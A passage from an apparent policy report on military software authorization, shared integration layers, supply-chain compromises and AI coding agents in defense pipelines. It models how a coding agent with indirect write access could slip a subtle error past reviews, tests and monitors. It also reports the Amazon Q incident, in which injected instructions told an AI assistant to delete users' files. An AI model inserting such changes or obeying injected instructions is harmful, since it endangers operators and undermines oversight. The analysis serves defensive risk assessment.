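In spring 2025, Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, announced the Software Fast Track, which is mainly for software the department buys. Vendors are to supply evidence about their products' security, including component lists and outside assessments, which the department hopes to use to approve the products faster. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army's Project Gatekeeper, which is also meant to speed up approval for vendors, went live in October 2026. A company could get through either program quickly and still have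 no cATO for its later updates.

The broadest of these reforms is the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which replaces the Risk Management Framework. In *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025), DoW promised a "continuously monitored, and actively defended environment", which sounds much like McKeown's memo. The construct's ten principles include continuous monitoring, automation, DevSecOps and reciprocity. The construct sets out how the department should handle security risk in all its systems, from design to daily operation, while a cATO is a status that a single system can have and lose.

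The department still supports cATO alongside the construct. In its September 2026 instruction, DoW directs its research and engineering office to promote data and automation standards that make continuous authorization possible. Carroll expects the construct to help most with containerized cloud applications, which are also best suited to a cATO. She doubts it will do much for new commercial products or for equipment that works far from a data center.

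### The Army's use on the battlefield

The Army has already used cATOs for software that soldiers carry into combat. In August 2024 Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that its equipment office for soldiers had used them for the situational awareness and battlefield command software in Nett Warrior, a smartphone-based kit worn on the chest that shows small-unit leaders the positions of friendly forces on a map. FedTech's *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025) reports this and a second case, Gabriel Nimbus, a big data platform that involves Army Cyber Command. Early in 2025 Garciga mentioned cATO again when he announced plans for pipelines at the Army's aviation and missile center.

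Nett Warrior shows that continuous approval extends beyond office software and experiments. If the map shows a friendly squad in the wrong place, a leader may send soldiers to that place or fire on the squad's actual position. The ability to correct such an error within days is an excellent reason to want a cATO, but a faulty release could also cause the same error.

FedTech, a magazine from the technology seller CDW, gives no figures on how often the Nett Warrior software changes and doesn't explain how it is monitored. Garciga spoke four months before the Army issued its own policy on cATO, though the department's criteria were already available. The Army policy calls for logs from whatever platform the software runs on, including equipment "at the tactical edge". Real-time monitoring must be harder there than in a data center, since a phone in the field may be out of contact for hours.

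### Whether continuous approval makes software safer

Supporters of cATO say it improves security as well as speed. Kroger argued in Defense News that constant monitoring keeps a system from drifting out of compliance between reviews, while attackers keep finding new methods. Arrington similarly compared the traditional ATO to a snapshot. It captures one version of the software on one version of the network, and the next patch changes both. In Carroll's example, the authorization package may be wrong by the time it reaches the front of the queue.

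This is convincing as criticism of the paper review. An official who reads last winter's scan results knows less about the system than one who sees this morning's. The difference is smaller when a program has a good assessor who reads the code, as some programs do.

A program must get a first ATO before it can get a cATO, so the cost of that first approval is one of the weaker arguments supporters make for cATO. The cost may well be a serious problem. FedTech quotes an industry group's estimate that delays in initial approval sometimes cost more than $1.5 million per system, and Dave Raley, who runs a Marine Corps software factory and contributed to the group's work, calls the waste "a massive problem".

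The main objection to a cATO is that it approves a process and nobody outside the team has to approve the code. Kroger agrees that this would be a mistake. In his article he insists that a proper cATO authorizes the system, not "the people and the process", and that a pipeline is no "magic wand". He wants each program to have at least one independent technical assessor who answers to the authorizing official's side and has access to the code, logs and dashboards.

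DoD chose something closer to what Kroger, the inventor of cATO, warned against. Its criteria base a cATO on continual assessment of the processes, the teams' skills and the platform, and one part of the checklist is headed "Authorize the People". Kroger and the department therefore differ on independent review of the code, the issue that matters most for coding agents. An independent person could at least open the code under Kroger's version. The department's criteria require the security assessment plan to cover manual code reviews, but they don't require an outsider to read each release.

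Under a cATO, tests and scanners still check every release, which is more than most traditional ATOs achieved. They are good at finding known flaws, forbidden components and leaked passwords, but much worse at detecting a wrong fuel calculation unless somebody wrote a test for it. Monitoring after release has the same weakness. Traditional assessments can miss such errors too, so this is a stronger argument against relying on a cATO to catch them than against replacing the old review with a cATO.

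Carroll found that earlier reforms mostly sped up the later steps of approval. They did not reduce the months that newcomers lose before an assessment begins. Until the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, they also left in place the incentives that favor delay. Stories of an "ATO in a day" come from programs that had already paid for their pipelines and knew their authorizing officials. Carroll credits the cATO criteria with encouraging automation and monitoring, and with making updates much faster once a program has its first ATO.

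Everything supporters promise depends on the monitoring, which programs rarely managed under the old framework. A program has to show a working dashboard to get a cATO. Keeping the dashboard useful takes money and staff every year, and the people monitoring it need to understand what it shows. Carroll describes security center staff who ask for administrator access to mission applications they don't fully understand, and program staff who worry that the people monitoring their systems will cause the outages they are supposed to prevent.

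## Integration layers and indirect write access

Much of the software inside an authorization boundary runs in the background, where users don't see it. A planner in an air operations center uses an application for tankers or fighters, and other programs carry data between these applications. A coding agent that can change those programs may be able to change what the planner sees, even without an account in the center.

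### What an integration layer does

An integration layer is the shared software through which command applications exchange data. These applications were usually built by different teams in different decades, and they record the same things differently. For example, one may store takeoff times in local time and another in universal time, or one may identify a tanker by its call sign and another by its tail number.

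An integration layer translates data between applications through adapters, small programs that each convert one application's records into a common format and back. The layer also routes messages, so that a new tanker schedule reaches the applications that need it. It often holds shared data in a common store, where every application can read the current schedule instead of keeping its own copy. It also controls which applications may call which others. For example, an airspace tool might have permission to read tanker schedules but not to change them.

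Developers like this arrangement because it saves work. If nine applications all exchanged data directly, they would need 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 links, each with its own translation. With a common format, they need nine adapters. Twenty applications would need 190 links or 20 adapters. Few real suites need every possible link, so the saving is usually smaller. But all the applications depend on the same format and store, and an error in either can affect any of them.

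Before integration layers, people often retyped the data by hand, as airmen did for dynamic targeting before Kessel Run's Chainsaw. Retyping was slow and caused many errors, but someone entering the same coordinates repeatedly had at least a chance of noticing a mistake, such as a location in the sea.

### Kessel Run's suite as a backbone

KRADOS, the Kessel Run suite that produces the air tasking order, is a real example of integration. In April 2021 Beachkofski, then Kessel Run's commander, said his unit had fielded nine applications "connected by a common data layer", according to Breaking Defense's *New Kessel Run Software For Speedy Targeting Gets ACC OK* (2021). A year earlier, Kessel Run was delivering stand-alone applications. Several of the nine already existed, so the connection between them was much of what was new.

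The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether military systems work under realistic conditions. Its fiscal year 2024 assessment, *Air Operations Center*, describes KRADOS as the intended "backbone" of the center, connecting applications through common data streams. A companion program, AppTX, is meant to move older applications into the same cloud environment.

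Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud* describes KRADOS, which links Jigsaw, the tanker planner, with Slapshot, which plans fighter and bomber missions, so planners can match the range and weapons of F-15 fighters to the KC-135 tankers available. Col. Frederick Coleman, who commanded the 609th Air Operations Center in Qatar, said that the software saves work automatically and that "anybody can access it". He presumably meant anybody with an account.

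Other applications in the suite also depend on shared data. MaiTai shows commanders which assets are available, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Triton consolidates information to create air tasking orders, according to Potomac Officers Club's *US Air Force KRADOS Application Slated for US Indo-Pacific Command Deployment*. A tanker record that starts in Jigsaw could plausibly end up in a fighter plan, a commander's display and the air tasking order.

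The 609th adopted the suite in stages. It first used KRADOS in operations for the Master Air Attack Plan, as Volpe reported in *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally*. This plan assigns aircraft to missions and is the basis for the air tasking order. The 609th switched fully to the suite on November 20, 2022, according to Kessel Run's *AFCENT’s 609th CAOC shifts to user-focused software suite*, which named the center in Hawaii as the next major focus.

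Most of the 21 centers are not that far along. In February 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine still described the older Increment 10.1 as the fielded system, with KRADOS rolling out as part of the Block 20 upgrades. DOT&E expects the centers to run a hybrid of the two for some time. In that hybrid, old and new applications have to exchange data, which takes more adapters. Kessel Run has called connecting legacy and modern systems a challenge, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force launches program to modernize Air Operations Centers*. The centers also use software from many other suppliers. DOT&E's *FY20 Air Force Programs* mentions third-party systems that combine command data from several sources and pass it on, each with its own program documentation.

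Public descriptions of KRADOS leave out most of what an outsider would need to trace an error through it. They don't specify whether the common data layer is one database, a stream of messages or both. They also don't specify which applications may write which records, what happens when data from two applications conflicts, or who may change the layer's code. The Air Force has good reasons to withhold some of this.

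It is more worrying that, according to DOT&E, the Air Force had not given the department's own testers enough data on "critical portions of the software supply chain" and on the unclassified development environments to plan adequate tests. Nobody had run a dedicated operational test of Block 20, and DOT&E had not approved a test strategy for it. Testers ran cyber tests at one center in October 2023 and February 2024, but operational constraints and system administrators' decisions kept them from including the Block 20 software present there.

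Air Force testers staged a limited attack on Kessel Run in August 2020, working remotely because of the pandemic. They found disciplined defenses but also risks to the mission, and DOT&E wanted further tests. In its fiscal year 2024 assessment, DOT&E recommended for the third consecutive year that the Air Force examine Block 20's supply chain, including the unclassified environment where developers work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) repeats the advice in general terms for software factories across the department. A coding agent would most likely work in these unclassified development environments.

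### Direct and indirect write access

A small graph helps show what such an agent could change. Each point is an account, a program, or a store of code or data. An arrow from one point to another means the first can change what the second contains or does.

**agent's identity → repository → pipeline → package → running service → data**

The agent's identity is the account it works under, which lets it submit changes to the repository and perhaps merge them. The code in the repository determines what the pipeline builds and often which tests it runs, because teams tend to keep the test files there too. The pipeline builds the code into a package, usually a container. Once the servers install the package, the service runs the new code and writes data under its own permissions.

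An actor in this graph has direct write access to a node if a single arrow leads from the actor to it, and indirect write access if the shortest path has two or more arrows. The agent has direct write access to the repository and indirect write access to everything after it. A database administrator in the operations center has direct write access to the data. A planner does too, but only to the records the application lets that planner edit.

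The actual path may have more steps. In 2020, for example, a separate Kessel Run unit at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia coordinated the delivery of new software to the centers. Indirect access remains as long as the unit at each added step passes the package along.

The graph shows the most that an agent could influence, which may be far more than it does influence. Let C be the set of changes its account can submit, R the set that reviewers accept, T the set that passes the pipeline's tests and scans, and D the set allowed by the people or rules that control deployment. Only changes in all four sets, C ∩ R ∩ T ∩ D, reach the running service. If that intersection contains nothing harmful, the path exists but is harmless. If tired reviewers accept nearly everything, the tests and deployment controls have to stop any harmful changes.

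The graph stops at the data because a planner who reads a strange number, unlike a program, can ask a colleague about it or ignore it.

### One edit to a tanker schedule

Suppose an operations center has a tanker-planning tool, a shared data store, and an adapter that copies tanker schedules from the tool to the store. Three other applications read the store: a fighter-planning tool, a program that assembles the air tasking order, and a map. Any real system is more complex than this example.

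The tanker tool used to give one figure for the fuel each tanker could pass to other aircraft. After an update, it gives two: the total and a reserve for emergencies. The store still has room for only one figure, which should be the total minus the reserve. A coding agent updates the adapter, but the new version copies the total and ignores the reserve.

One tanker can give 90,000 pounds of fuel, including a 15,000-pound reserve. The store should show 75,000 pounds but now shows 90,000. At 11,000 pounds per fighter, 75,000 pounds is enough for six fighters, but the fighter planners assign eight because they see the wrong figure. Those eight will take 88,000 pounds, leaving 2,000 of the reserve.

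On most days, all eight fighters would get their fuel and the tanker would go home. The error would matter when a damaged or delayed aircraft needed the reserve. The result would be the same whether the agent misread the specification or left out the reserve on purpose, and the changed line of code could look the same too.

An edit could change anything the same adapter writes to the tanker records, such as times, positions and fuel, or leave out a tanker. It would apply to every schedule until someone corrected it, whereas a planner's typing mistake spoils one record.

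If the adapter can only read the tanker tool's records, the edit could not change them, and the tanker planners would still see the correct total and reserve. If the store accepts only tanker data from this adapter, the edit could not change airspace records either. It also could not recall an order already sent to the squadrons, and it would not let the agent log in to the center, look at the store, or find out which missions used the wrong number.

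The error would still spread well beyond the adapter, because all three applications that read the store would get the wrong figure at once. The fighter tool would then save its own plan, with eight aircraft on one tanker, and other programs would use that plan as input. Anyone who looked up where the plan came from would find the fighter tool, which had worked correctly.

People could stop the error at several points. Coleman stressed that a center still needs "a team of experts" to advise the commander, who makes the decision. If the tanker and fighter planners sit in the same room, one of them may well mention the reserve. That is less likely when they work far apart, and they then depend more on the data in the store. Coleman wanted to be able to plan an order in Qatar in the morning, continue it in South Carolina and hand it to Virginia for the next shift. He had a good reason, since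 a missile could destroy a single large headquarters.

DoW requires software to have ways to roll back to an earlier version. Reinstalling the old adapter would stop the new code from writing more wrong figures, but those already written would stay in the store. Someone would still have to find and recalculate the fighter plans that relied on them.

### Why shared components reach further

The adapter serves one application, but developers also build on parts that many applications share. One such part is the base image, a starting point for containers that typically includes basic operating system files and common libraries. In the graph, an arrow runs from the base image to every package that a team builds on it.

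In a suite of nine applications and nine adapters that all use the same base image, an edit to one adapter directly changes one running service, while an edit to the base image can change all 18. The change to the image takes effect when each team next rebuilds its software, so a team that keeps using an older version gets it later or not at all.

Pipeline settings can affect just as many services if all 18 share a pipeline. The settings determine which libraries go into a build, which tests run and where the finished package goes, so changing them can alter a package even if its source code stays the same. A change that weakens a gate also enlarges the set T for all 18 services.

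Edits to more widely shared components are usually less precise. A base image has code for handling dates and network connections but none specific to tankers. If an edit to its date library shifted all times by an hour, the error would appear in all 18 services and somebody would probably notice it that morning. The missing fuel reserve is easier to overlook because it affects one kind of record and the resulting numbers are believable. An agent's access to a modest adapter may therefore deserve more attention than the adapter's place in the system suggests.

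In its September 2026 instruction, DoW tells military organizations to reuse software by default and to draw on a common catalog, the "enterprise digital arsenal". The catalog includes development platforms, pipelines, container images and the code that configures servers. It is meant partly to make software portable across classification levels and to units with no connection to the main networks. A container image that a team edits on an unclassified network may become part of a secret system.

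DoW also wants authorizing officials to accept a shared component's standard evidence instead of reassessing the component. This addresses the failure of reuse that Carroll described, but it also means that fewer people examine the component independently. The tradeoff is probably good for ordinary security flaws, because one well-maintained image is easier to repair than 50 neglected ones, but it is less attractive for subtle errors that the standard evidence doesn't cover.

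The policy can also create unplanned paths into command software. It promotes "InnerSource", under which people anywhere in the department may propose changes to shared code and its maintainers decide what to accept. An agent that works for a personnel office could improve a date library that a planning tool also uses, and neither team would think of that agent as working on command software. The law behind the policy exempts code written mainly for national security systems, so the planning tool's own code may not be shared, but the general-purpose libraries it uses are more likely to be.

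### How this differs from other kinds of access

An operations center already has people with accounts, and the next-generation program that Defense One describes would add AI tools for planners and operators. A coding agent's position differs from that of both the account holders and those tools.

| Actor | What it can change | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a user account | The records that the planner's role allows, usually one at a time | At once |
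| System administrator | Programs, settings and data on the servers the administrator runs | At once |
| AI that recommends actions | Nothing directly, since a person accepts or rejects the advice | When the person acts on it |
| Coding agent with indirect write access | How a program treats every record of a certain kind | After others accept and deploy the code |

An administrator has much more power over one center than the agent does, and can use it immediately. The agent has to wait for other people and may never learn whether its change arrived. But an administrator at one center cannot normally affect the others, while the same package may go to many of them.

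Safeguards for one kind of access may not cover another. A rule that an officer must approve each recommendation from an AI system wouldn't apply to the adapter, which makes no recommendations. The two kinds of access can also combine. If an advisory system reads the store and suggests sending eight fighters to the tanker, the officer may check its reasoning and find it sound, because the mistake is in the fuel figure the system started from.

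The agent would not appear in a list of the center's accounts either. To find it, an investigator would have to trace the wrong record back to the service that wrote it, then to the package, the repository and finally the account that submitted the change. Provenance records, the machine-readable histories of where software came from and how it was built, help with the middle of that search by connecting a package to its source. DoW requires them for software it develops, buys or operates. The investigator would still have to work out first which service wrote the wrong record.

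### What limits the effect

Once the code is running, the permissions of the service the agent edited matter more than the agent's own. DoW requires developers to address "least privilege", the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs. An adapter that can write only tanker schedules cannot alter a target list, whatever its code contains. This is probably the most dependable limit in the example, but teams often keep a service's permissions in configuration files that the pipeline installs. If the agent can edit those files too, the graph needs another arrow, and the permissions limit the agent less firmly. Someone else should have to approve changes to those files.

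Separate networks also limit the agent. In 2020, DOT&E described air operations centers as using the secret network, a top-secret intelligence network and coalition networks. An agent on an unclassified network cannot read the day's schedule on the secret one or adjust its code in response. Anything it wanted to happen there would have to be in the package from the start, which makes a precisely timed effect much harder. But the fuel error needs no timing. It would cross with the approved package and affect every schedule, and the separation would make it harder for developers outside to see what had gone wrong.

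The shared store can also check each message before accepting it. If it accepts any fuel figure from zero to 200,000 pounds, it will catch a negative number or a misplaced decimal that gives 900,000, but it will accept both 75,000 and 90,000 even if only one is correct. Coleman recalled that a misplaced comma could crash the old planning system, which was bad design but made the problem obvious. A better check would compare the fuel figure with the total and the reserve, which requires the store to receive all three numbers. It also helps to have different people or agents write the check and the adapter, since a single author could build the same misunderstanding into both.

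The remaining protection is a second source of the same information, such as the tanker tool's own screen or possibly the tanker crew's fuel plan. The map is not a second source, because it reads the same store as the fighter tool and both would show the same wrong figure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force is working toward a "single pane of glass", one screen that combines several programs so that planners needn't switch between monitors. If that screen takes its fuel figures only from the shared store, planners would no longer see a reserve listed on one monitor and missing from the next, and the tanker's crew might be the first to notice the error.

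## Harmful code delivered through trusted software updates

An operations center that installs an approved package depends on the people and tools that produced it, as civilian companies depend on their software suppliers. In several well-documented civilian cases, a supplier's update carried harmful code. These cases give some idea of how far such code can spread and how long it can go unnoticed.

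### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He had tampered with a compiler, the tool that builds a program from its source code. The compiler produced a login program that accepted a password of his choosing, although the source code of both programs showed no sign of the tampering. He concluded that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who run code from someone they can't trust.

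Thompson used a compiler as his example, but he said any program that handles other programs would have worked, and a modern pipeline contains many of them. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system, so the US military had considered the problem before he did.

He advised trusting only code you wrote entirely yourself, which nobody can do, least of all an organization that builds on more than a thousand ready-made containers. But he was right that someone who reviews the source code must still trust that the build tools turned it into the same program.

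### SolarWinds

In 2020, attackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service did this on a large scale through Orion, a network-monitoring product that much of the federal government ran. They were outsiders who broke into the network of Orion's maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, in January 2019 at the earliest, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *Cybersecurity* (2022). In October 2019 they made a trial run with harmless code. The releases that SolarWinds published between March and June 2020 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to get into a customer's systems.

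SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* states that the attackers interfered with the automated system that built Orion from the company's source code, and never changed the source code itself. Reading every line in the repository would not have revealed the malicious code, as Thompson had warned.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. The Washington Times (2021) gives slightly higher figures of nine federal agencies and 100 companies, which is still less than 1% of the customers who may have downloaded it. The attackers wanted intelligence from particular targets, and each additional break-in would have raised the risk of detection. They also could not reach customers who had never installed the update or who ran it on a server without internet access, because the backdoor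 had to contact its operators before they could use it.

The Defense Department was among the customers. In April 2021, David McKeown, who ten months later would sign the department's memo on continuous authority to operate, told senators that the department had 1,500 copies of Orion and that 560 of them contained the backdoor. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Future Cybersecurity Architectures* (2021) records him saying that neither the department's sensors nor the teams it sent to examine some of the systems had found any sign that the attackers had used the backdoor. Outsiders can't check this very well because the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022) is classified, and the public can see only a redacted copy.

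The backdoor went undiscovered for about nine months after the first affected release. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, detected intruders in its own network in November 2020 and traced them to the update, and the government issued an emergency directive on December 13. The Justice Department had come close to discovering the backdoor in late May 2020, when it noticed that a server running a trial copy of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet, according to *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, which quotes reporting by *Wired*. The department called in two outside companies, but none of them recognized what they had found.

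### XZ Utils

In the XZ Utils case, the project's maintainer gave the attacker access. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless improvement, then sent more.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was slow and should let somebody else take over. Collin answered that his capacity was limited and that Tan might get a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Tan could merge changes, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found that Tan did most of the project's maintenance that year, including its translations and its build system. Most of this work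 was useful, and it put Tan in a position to publish releases that others would accept.

On February 24, 2024, Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on an affected computer without logging in. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Tan created and signed the releases containing the backdoor. As with SolarWinds, the released package contained code that was not in the repository.

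The backdoor came to light 33 days later. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, noticed that logins on his test machines were using too much computing power and taking about half a second longer than before. He investigated, found the backdoor, and made it public on March 29 in a message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Przymus and Durieux say that luck helped him, which seems right because very few people would investigate a half-second delay.

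An automated tool had also alerted developers of Red Hat's versions of Linux to memory errors in the new release in early March. Tan published a supposed fix and a false explanation for the errors, then quietly changed the backdoor so that they stopped. The warning was correct, but it went to the person who had caused the problem. A software team could easily make the same mistake by asking a coding agent to explain why the agent's own change failed a test.

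The harm was small because Freund found the malicious code early. The affected versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux, such as the development version of Fedora, and the regular releases at the time, Fedora 38 and 39, never had them, according to Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094*. Nobody can say how many organizations the code would have reached, but *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) gives a rough idea, reporting that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. Those two versions of Linux run a large share of the world's servers.

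In August 2025, more than 16 months after the backdoor was discovered, Haruyama (2025) wrote to the Debian project that ten of its official base images still contained it and were available on a public download site. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) published the finding. Probably few people were still using these old test images, but anyone who built a container on one would have reintroduced the backdoor.

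### An AI coding assistant

Attackers have since started to target AI coding tools. In July 2025 an outsider got a change into the public code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers add to their code editor. The change added plain-English instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's release process automatically included the change in the next version sent to users.

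According to Amazon's security bulletin on the incident, the intruder made a syntax error that kept the instructions from taking effect, so no customer lost anything. Amazon's own checks did not protect customers. Outside researchers reported the problem, and Amazon published a clean version within about a week of the bad one.

Unlike the older cases, this attack used a paragraph of English instructions, which a pipeline scanner that looks for known flaws and leaked passwords would probably not stop. A coding assistant also acts with the permissions of the programmer who runs it. If the attacker had asked for small changes to the programmer's code instead of mass deletion, the changes would have appeared under the programmer's name, and probably nobody would have found them within a week.

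### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, an accidental fault in a CrowdStrike update did more visible damage than either backdoor. CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on all their computers, and it regularly sends them small data files that help the software recognize new attacks. One of that day's files made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to large organizations whose services the public relied on.

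CrowdStrike had an automated check that was supposed to reject such a file, but the check had a bug. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company released the file because it had run a stress test in March, it trusted the check, and four earlier files of the same type had worked. Continuous authority to operate relies on similar reasoning. The monitoring it requires would have caught this failure immediately, but everyone else also noticed it immediately.

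CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't restart the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the affected software to be online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The military sensibly requires that software be able to return to an earlier version, but that ability would not have saved much of this time.

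### The National Security Agency's November outage

Security patches can also cause outages, even on classified networks. On November 17, 2026, the National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network for exchanging classified information began to fail, and the disruption lasted three days. The agency told staff to arrive at staggered times, because logins put the most strain on the system, and closed its Maryland campus to most employees on the first evening (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

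Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching. He saw no signs of a cyberattack, ABC News reported (2026). The agency's intelligence work apparently continued. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, cites two people who said a site in Georgia covering the Middle East had workplace interruptions but no harm to its operations.

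The outage shows that an update to a common piece of civilian software can disable a classified network for days without any attacker. Hurried patching may have been the cause, although the NSA called the work "scheduled routine maintenance". Matishak reported during the outage that nobody had said whether AI had found the flaw behind the patches. Leaving a known flaw open could have been worse, so the outage is a reason to test patches on a few systems first rather than avoid them.

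### Reach and discovery

| Case | Who made the change | Reach | Time from release to discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Spies inside the supplier's network | Up to 18,000 customers, of whom the attackers hacked about 100 | About nine months | A customer found intruders in its own network |
| XZ Utils | A trusted co-maintainer | Mostly test editions of Linux | 33 days | An engineer looked into slow logins |
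| Amazon Q | An outsider | Users who installed one version, with no known harm | About a week | Outside researchers reported it |
| CrowdStrike | The supplier, by mistake | 8.5 million devices | Almost none | Computers crashed |
| NSA | The agency's own maintenance, by mistake | One agency's internal network | Almost none | The network failed |

How widely an update spread had little to do with how soon people noticed the problem. CrowdStrike's file reached the most computers and caused the most obvious trouble, so customers knew within minutes. The SolarWinds backdoor also went to thousands of organizations, but Orion kept working normally, and the backdoor went unnoticed the longest. Nobody discovered any of the three deliberate changes by reading the code before release, and in the two older cases people had misunderstood an earlier warning sign.

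The times in the table probably understate how long deliberate changes generally go undetected, because the table can only include cases that somebody eventually discovered.

Users who updated slowly did better in the XZ case. In the invented example of a planning team under a traditional ATO, finished releases waited 60, 45, 30 or 15 days before users got them. If each release had included the compromised version of XZ Utils on the day that version came out, the two that waited longest would not yet have reached users when Freund published his warning. Under a cATO, most would have reached users the next day. In practice, a military program would be unlikely to build on a test edition of Linux. A delay of this length would not have helped against SolarWinds either, and it would have left ordinary flaws unpatched in the meantime. To protect against both malicious updates and ordinary flaws,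 a program could install security patches quickly and wait a few weeks before adopting new versions that don't fix anything urgent.

### Similarities to a military pipeline

A military pipeline most resembles these civilian channels at the receiving end. SolarWinds' customers installed the update because it came from SolarWinds and had a valid signature, and nobody expected them to inspect it. An air operations center handles packages from its software factory in much the same way. If the factory or one of its suppliers lets harmful code through, the center's own controls will mostly treat it as approved software.

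Attackers have good reason to target the build system in both settings, which is presumably why the Defense Department treats pipelines as critical infrastructure. Military programs also share many components, so they could face the same problem as the old Debian images. A factory that withdraws a faulty base image still has to find every container built on it, including those on ships and other systems that are seldom connected.

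### Differences from a military pipeline

The largest difference is isolation. The SolarWinds backdoor had to contact its operators, and Tan would have needed to connect to a computer to use the XZ backdoor. A secret network with no route to the internet prevents both connections. This may partly explain why the department found no damage from its 560 copies of Orion, although no official gave this explanation and the public record doesn't say which networks those copies were on.

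Isolation protects much less against code that simply does the wrong thing. The CrowdStrike file needed no further outside contact once it had arrived, and the PHP patches caused trouble on a classified network. The tanker adapter that ignored the fuel reserve is another example, and a coding agent could introduce the same error through indirect write access.

Far fewer people could also discover the problem by chance. Orion had thousands of customers, including a security company that found intruders in its own network. Anyone could download XZ Utils and wonder why it was slow. A tanker-planning tool runs in 21 centers at most, and outside researchers can't get a copy, so its errors reach fewer places but may last longer. The planners partly make up for this because they know roughly how much fuel a tanker carries, while hardly any of SolarWinds' customers knew what traffic Orion should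 send.

Once a problem is found, the military is probably better placed to respond than a collection of private companies. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, attributed the Defense Department's quick response in 2021 to its central command over its networks. According to Federal News Network, headquarters could order every unit to install a patch, check for intruders and report back. Civilian agencies and companies had to be persuaded or find out for themselves.

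The attackers also had to work much harder for their access than a coding agent would. The Russian spies spent about nine months inside SolarWinds before their trial run, and Tan contributed for more than a year before being able to merge anything. A team gives a coding agent permission to propose changes on its first day, and may give it much of the routine maintenance that Tan used to earn trust. However, the team knows which account belongs to the agent and can insist that someone else approve its work, while Tan could eventually publish releases alone. The attackers had already decided to do harm, so their success is not evidence that a model would pursue its own aims.

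The best defense to come out of these cases solves only part of the problem. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results. If an attacker alters one build, it won't match the others, which makes this a decent practical answer to the problem Thompson described. But if a coding agent writes the wrong fuel formula into the source code and a reviewer accepts it, all three builds will contain the same error and the comparison won't detect it.

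## AI coding agents in military software pipelines

Whether a coding agent could put a wrong fuel formula into a real command system depends on what the military uses such agents for and how much it lets them do on their own. Little is public about how the military uses them, but a Defense Department working group has published recommended limits in a scale of six autonomy levels for AI in software development.

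### From code completion to unattended agents

A code completion tool suggests how a line or function might continue as the developer types. To fix the tanker planner that mishandled half-hour time zones, the developer would still have to find the faulty function, start rewriting it, and accept or reject each suggestion. Many of these tools also have a chat window and can comment on existing code, but the developer makes every change.

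A developer gives a coding agent a task rather than an unfinished line of code to complete. The developer could describe the wrong takeoff times in a sentence, and the agent would search the repository, edit the function, write a test, run it, and try again if it failed. The developer would then use or discard the finished change. The Pentagon's definition of such tools, as MeriTalk reports it, covers code generation, testing, debugging and deployment, "with human oversight".

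The same agent can run unattended. The team connects it to the pipeline, where a new bug report, a failed test or a nightly schedule starts it, and somebody finds its proposed change in the morning. Its abilities are much the same as before, but nobody interrupts it when it starts editing the wrong file. Several agents can also divide the work, with one assigning tasks to the others.

A team can't always tell from the product whether it is using code completion or background agents, because an editor may run both. Under the Department of War working group's guide, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, background work needs the same planned checks as pipeline work, even if the developer is at the keyboard.

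### A canceled purchase for tens of thousands of developers

On February 19, 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and the Army asked companies to offer AI coding tools for the department's developers, both assistants for code editors and command-line agents. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* reports that the tools had to qualify for impact level 5, the highest for unclassified work. The department also wanted versions for networks with no outside connection, and a way to mark which code an AI had generated. Officials argued that developers lacked tools "commonplace in the commercial sector" and that this slowed the delivery of important software.

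The department never awarded a contract under this call. On April 20, about six weeks after companies' first submissions were due, the Army canceled it "in its entirety", according to Army Contracting Command's *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026). The Army gave no reason in the notice and encouraged companies to watch for future opportunities, but the department doesn't appear to have announced a replacement.

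Military developers may still have such tools. Officials had complained only that access was not standardized across the department, which leaves room for individual programs and contractors to buy their own. Two months before the call, the Air Force's personnel office had made a smaller inquiry, *AI-Powered Software Development and Modernization* (2025), asking companies about "fully autonomous coding practices" for new programs and for reworking existing ones. That was market research, and the office presumably had administrative software in mind.

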